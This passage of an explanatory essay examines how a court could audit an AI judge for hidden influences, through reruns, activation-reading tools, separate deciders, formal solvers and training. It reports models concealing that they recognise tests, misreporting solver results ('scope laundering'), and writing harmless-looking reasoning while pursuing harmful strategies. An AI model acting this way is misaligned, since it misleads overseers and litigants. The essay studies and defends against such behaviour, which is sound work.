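Detecting small effects takes far more runs. In an evenly balanced case, an examiner would need about 4,400 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point effect. Looking for effects of that size across many cases would usually make more sense.

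### What the audit misses

The examiner removed the clerk's note because it was obviously improper, but it may not occur to anyone to vary the order of the exhibits, the landlord's surname or the spelling mistakes in the tenant's letter. Testing every combination of 20 such details would take more than a million versions of the file. A language model can suggest further details to vary, as in the loan and hiring experiments, but the list may still be incomplete.

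Barez and colleagues point out that a model that mentions every planted cue may still leave out other influences. For an AI judge, passing the deposit audit likewise rules out only the influences that the examiner tested.

An unchanged ruling doesn't show that the note had no influence either, because the clerk's preference may also appear in an email. Models can have similar internal backups. When researchers block one route to an answer, another can take over, which Barez and colleagues call the "Hydra Effect".

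Edits can also make an influence look larger than it is. Barez and colleagues warn that when researchers alter a model's reasoning text, the answer may change only because the altered text is unlike anything the model would write. Similarly, deleting a clause from a statute could change the ruling only because the edited statute looks unusual. The examiner could check for this by deleting a clause that doesn't matter to the case, such as one on interest, and seeing whether the ruling changes as much.

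Models also often recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, reports that in testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The altered files should therefore look like ordinary ones and arrive through the same channel.

### Reading the model's internal activity

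Reading an AI judge's internal activations might reveal influences that nobody thought to vary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, built at Anthropic, that translates a model's activations into ordinary language. One copy of the model describes the activations in writing, and another copy tries to rebuild them from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activations accurately, so a description that leaves out important information gets a lower reward.

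The tool picked up facts about users, such as their sex or occupation, that the model could infer from context. It also found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed their case studies by other methods. For the deposit ruling, the tool might produce "the clerk wants the landlord to win" at a point where the written reasoning mentions only the exception.

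That would be a useful lead, but it wouldn't prove that the note mattered. Training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a description may include plausible details that are wrong. A model can also represent a fact without using it. Any AI judge that has read the note probably represents the clerk's preference somewhere, even if that preference doesn't affect its ruling.

To show that a model used something, researchers have to suppress the relevant activity and see whether the answer changes. Barez and colleagues recommend this but warn that suppressing one thing can disturb others, and that the most detailed methods scale poorly to large models. They add that methods that need less computation, including probes and translation into text, give only coarse or correlational evidence. They also suggest training a separate model to tell reasoning that produced an answer from reasoning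 that merely sounds right, though it's unclear whether such a checker would learn the real difference.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved method for reading out the concepts in a model's intermediate layers. In their tests, it found the intermediate values a model used in its reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions did, but they describe the work as preliminary.

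In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on near-term safety work of this kind. The team finds it tractable to translate internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A court should be at least as cautious. It could use a reading of the AI judge's internal activity to decide what to change in the case file, then rely on reruns to show whether the change affects the ruling.

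The need for such tools is growing because written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a similar trend in the institute's tests of unreleased models.

Internal readings also require access to the model's internals, which a court renting a commercial model wouldn't normally have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained translators for several popular open models, so a court running one of those models could try the method itself.

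### A decider that sees only the findings

A court could also try to design the system so that the stated reasons have to determine the ruling. In one design, a model reads the whole file and writes findings, such as "The bill arrived on day 32" and "The landlord sent the list on day 34". A separate decider receives only the findings and the statute, and has to derive the ruling from them. If the findings don't mention the clerk's note, the decider can't respond to it directly.

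The decider can't go back to the original material, unlike the models that ignored edits to their checklists. The design also makes audits easier, since an examiner can change "day 32" to "day 20" in a short list of findings instead of changing it consistently throughout a long file.

The court would still have to check that the decider uses the findings. The decider might habitually favour landlords, or respond to a sympathetic tone. The court could reduce both risks by calling the parties A and B and requiring plain statements of fact, though the statute may reveal which party is the landlord.

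Short findings also leave things out. If the decider needs to know when the landlord ordered the repair, it should have to ask the fact-finder for another finding, which would become part of the published opinion. Otherwise it might guess.

### Formal rules and a solver

The judgment can come from a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, rather than directly from a language model. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes one such system, LexGuard, in which language models act as prosecution and defence and propose facts and statutes. The system looks up those statutes in a library of rules written in formal logic. The solver then works out whether the facts satisfy each rule and its exceptions. If the two sides propose conflicting facts, the solver identifies the conflict.

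For the deposit case, a programmer could write the exception in either of these ways:

- Broad rule: the landlord is excused if bill day > 30.
- Narrow rule: the landlord is excused if bill day > 30 and list day ≤ bill day.

The bill came on day 32 and the list on day 34, so the landlord wins under the broad rule and loses under the narrow one. Either way, the ruling follows from the stated facts and rule, and anyone can check it. But the parties disagree about which rule the statute contains, and the solver can't settle that.

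Formal rules work best where there is little to interpret. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn tax forms and their instructions into programs. They checked the programs cell by cell against tax returns from human-written software and repaired the errors. The finished programs got every cell right on 51 returns held back for testing, while the most advanced language model reached only 66% accuracy by itself. This kind of checking works for tax forms because every box has a correct number, but there is no such answer key for whether a landlord acted "promptly".

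Contracts are harder. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, tested whether clauses from real non-disclosure agreements supported particular statements about them. With P for the clause and H for the statement, they used strict definitions:

- Entailment: P and not-H can't both be true.
- Contradiction: P and H can't both be true.
- Neutral: neither of these holds.

Lawyers often accept conclusions that fail this test. For example, one clause covered all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Most readers would conclude that this includes spoken information, but that conclusion strictly requires the extra assumption that speech is a form of disclosure. When the researchers relabelled an existing collection using their definitions, they changed 109 labels, 89 of them to neutral.

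They then compared three methods. In the first, a model answered directly. In the second, it translated the clause and the statement into logic and stated what the solver would find. In the third, the researchers ran the solver on the translation.

| Model | Direct answer | Model reports the solver's result | Solver actually runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
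| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Running the solver lowered accuracy for every model, and much of the shortfall must come from bad translations. Wang and colleagues emphasise that a solver is stricter than a language model, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the correct labels were themselves based on strict logic. After three rounds of repair, the code was still unusable in 28.7% of cases for Llama and 23.6% for DeepSeek, though in none for Claude. Translations also added assumptions, such as permissions and continuing duties that weren't in a clause about returning materials on request.

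The models often misreported the solver's result. In 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen, the model reported an entailment or a contradiction when the solver's result was neutral. Qwen's figure falls to 28.6% when unusable code is excluded. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", because the model presents informal reasoning as the output of a formal check. An AI judge could likewise write that the formal rules require judgment for the landlord when the solver had not found that they do. To prevent this, the court would have to run the solver itself and publish the rules, the facts and the result.

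Wang and colleagues also propose using a solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would turn a neutral result into a definite one. A lawyer can then decide whether to accept them. In the deposit case, the missing assumption might be that the exception continues after the bill arrives. A human judge could rule on that question, and the opinion would record that the case depended on it.

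### Training a model to follow the facts

Training might make a language model's rulings depend more closely on legally important facts. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, trained small open models to decide Chinese criminal cases in four steps: extract the facts, analyse the statutes, determine the charge and set the sentence. The small models first learned to imitate reasoning that a larger model had written for real cases. A second stage of training rewarded them for matching the court's decision, for including all four steps and for keeping the steps consistent with one another.

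The researchers then tested whether the model's decisions depended on the facts. Legal collaborators edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. A model passed if the statute it cited, the charge or the sentence changed in the direction the law required. Qwen2.5-7B passed in 43% of cases before training, 61% after learning from the examples and 83% after both stages.

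The larger model always knew the court's decision when it wrote the examples, and in early trials it tended to start from that decision and argue backwards. A model trained on those examples passed only 60% of the time, even after both stages. Requiring the examples to reason forwards from the facts raised this to 83%. A court that trained its AI judge on published opinions could have the same problem if human judges wrote many of those opinions to defend a conclusion they had already reached.

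The result is better evidence that the facts drive the decision than that the written reasoning does, which is how Kang and colleagues interpret it. A model that linked drug quantities directly to criminal sentences would also pass the test, whatever reasoning it wrote. To test the reasoning itself, they would have to edit a written step and leave the facts unchanged. They acknowledge that some failures remain and that the example reasoning may be post-hoc.

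The test also changed only facts that should matter, so it can't show whether the model ignores irrelevant ones. The reward for consistency is similarly limited because it relies on patterns in past cases, such as the usual sentences for a charge. A model can earn it by matching those patterns, even if they are biased.

Training on the reasoning text can make it less honest. Barez and colleagues describe research in which the reward included a check on the reasoning text, and models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while pursuing harmful strategies. If a court penalised its AI judge for mentioning clerks' notes, the judge might still follow them but stop mentioning them. Rewarding the judge for giving the same ruling with and without the notes would be safer.

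### How a cue can still shape the findings

All of these designs depend on someone or something choosing the findings. Suppose the contractor in the deposit case had also emailed the bill on day 28, but the landlord didn't open the email. After reading the clerk's note, the fact-finder leaves out the email and writes only that the paper bill arrived on day 32. That finding is true, and a separate decider or a solver would correctly apply the broad rule to it and decide for the landlord. A model trained to reason in four steps could leave out the same fact in its first step, and its later steps would still be consistent.

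The ruling would rest entirely on the published reasons, yet the tenant would still have lost her deposit because of the clerk's note. These designs can ensure that the ruling depends on the findings, but not that the findings are complete.

The examiner can apply the rerun audit to the findings instead of the ruling. If the fact-finder mentions the email in 90 of 100 runs without the note but in only 50 with it, the note influenced the findings. The court could also show both parties the draft findings before the decision. A tenant who knows about the email can point out that it's missing, which is much easier than working out why a model gave the exception so much weight.

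A cue can also affect how a model interprets the statute, because a model that has read the clerk's note may prefer the broad rule. A court could prevent this by having the rules written and published before anyone files a case, as in a library like LexGuard's. It should also remove private recommendations from the file before any model reads it. That would exclude the clerk's note, but not influences that nobody recognises as improper.

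### Reporting the results

Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers and developers rigorously test the faithfulness of reasoning text before treating it as a sufficient explanation, and report the results alongside any claim that the text explains the model. They don't want people to stop using reasoning text, which still helps with communication and monitoring.

One survey examined how often researchers rely on a model's written reasoning being a true account of its computation. It covered 1,000 papers, dated from April 2024 to June 2025, whose abstracts mentioned chain of thought. GPT-4o read excerpts and sorted the papers by the kind of claim they made. In 217 papers, the method or a safety argument depended on the reasoning being a true account. Another 152 presented the reasoning as an explanation but didn't base a method or safety argument on it. The share of papers in the first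 group didn't fall over the period.

Only 13 of the papers concerned law or finance, and three of those depended on the reasoning text in this way. With so few papers, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 54%, so we can't tell from the survey whether legal researchers are more careful than others. Barez and colleagues discuss legal work that includes prompts leading a model through a legal syllogism before it predicts a judgment. The legal researchers called the results more explainable because the reasoning was structured and cited legal sources, but a post-hoc rationalization could also have both features.

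Barez and colleagues leave open which tests to require and what results are good enough. For an AI judge, a court could start by publishing the model version, the changes examiners made to the files, how often each change altered the ruling, and how often the opinions disclosed the influences examiners found. It should also publish the list of details examiners varied, so litigants can suggest others to test.
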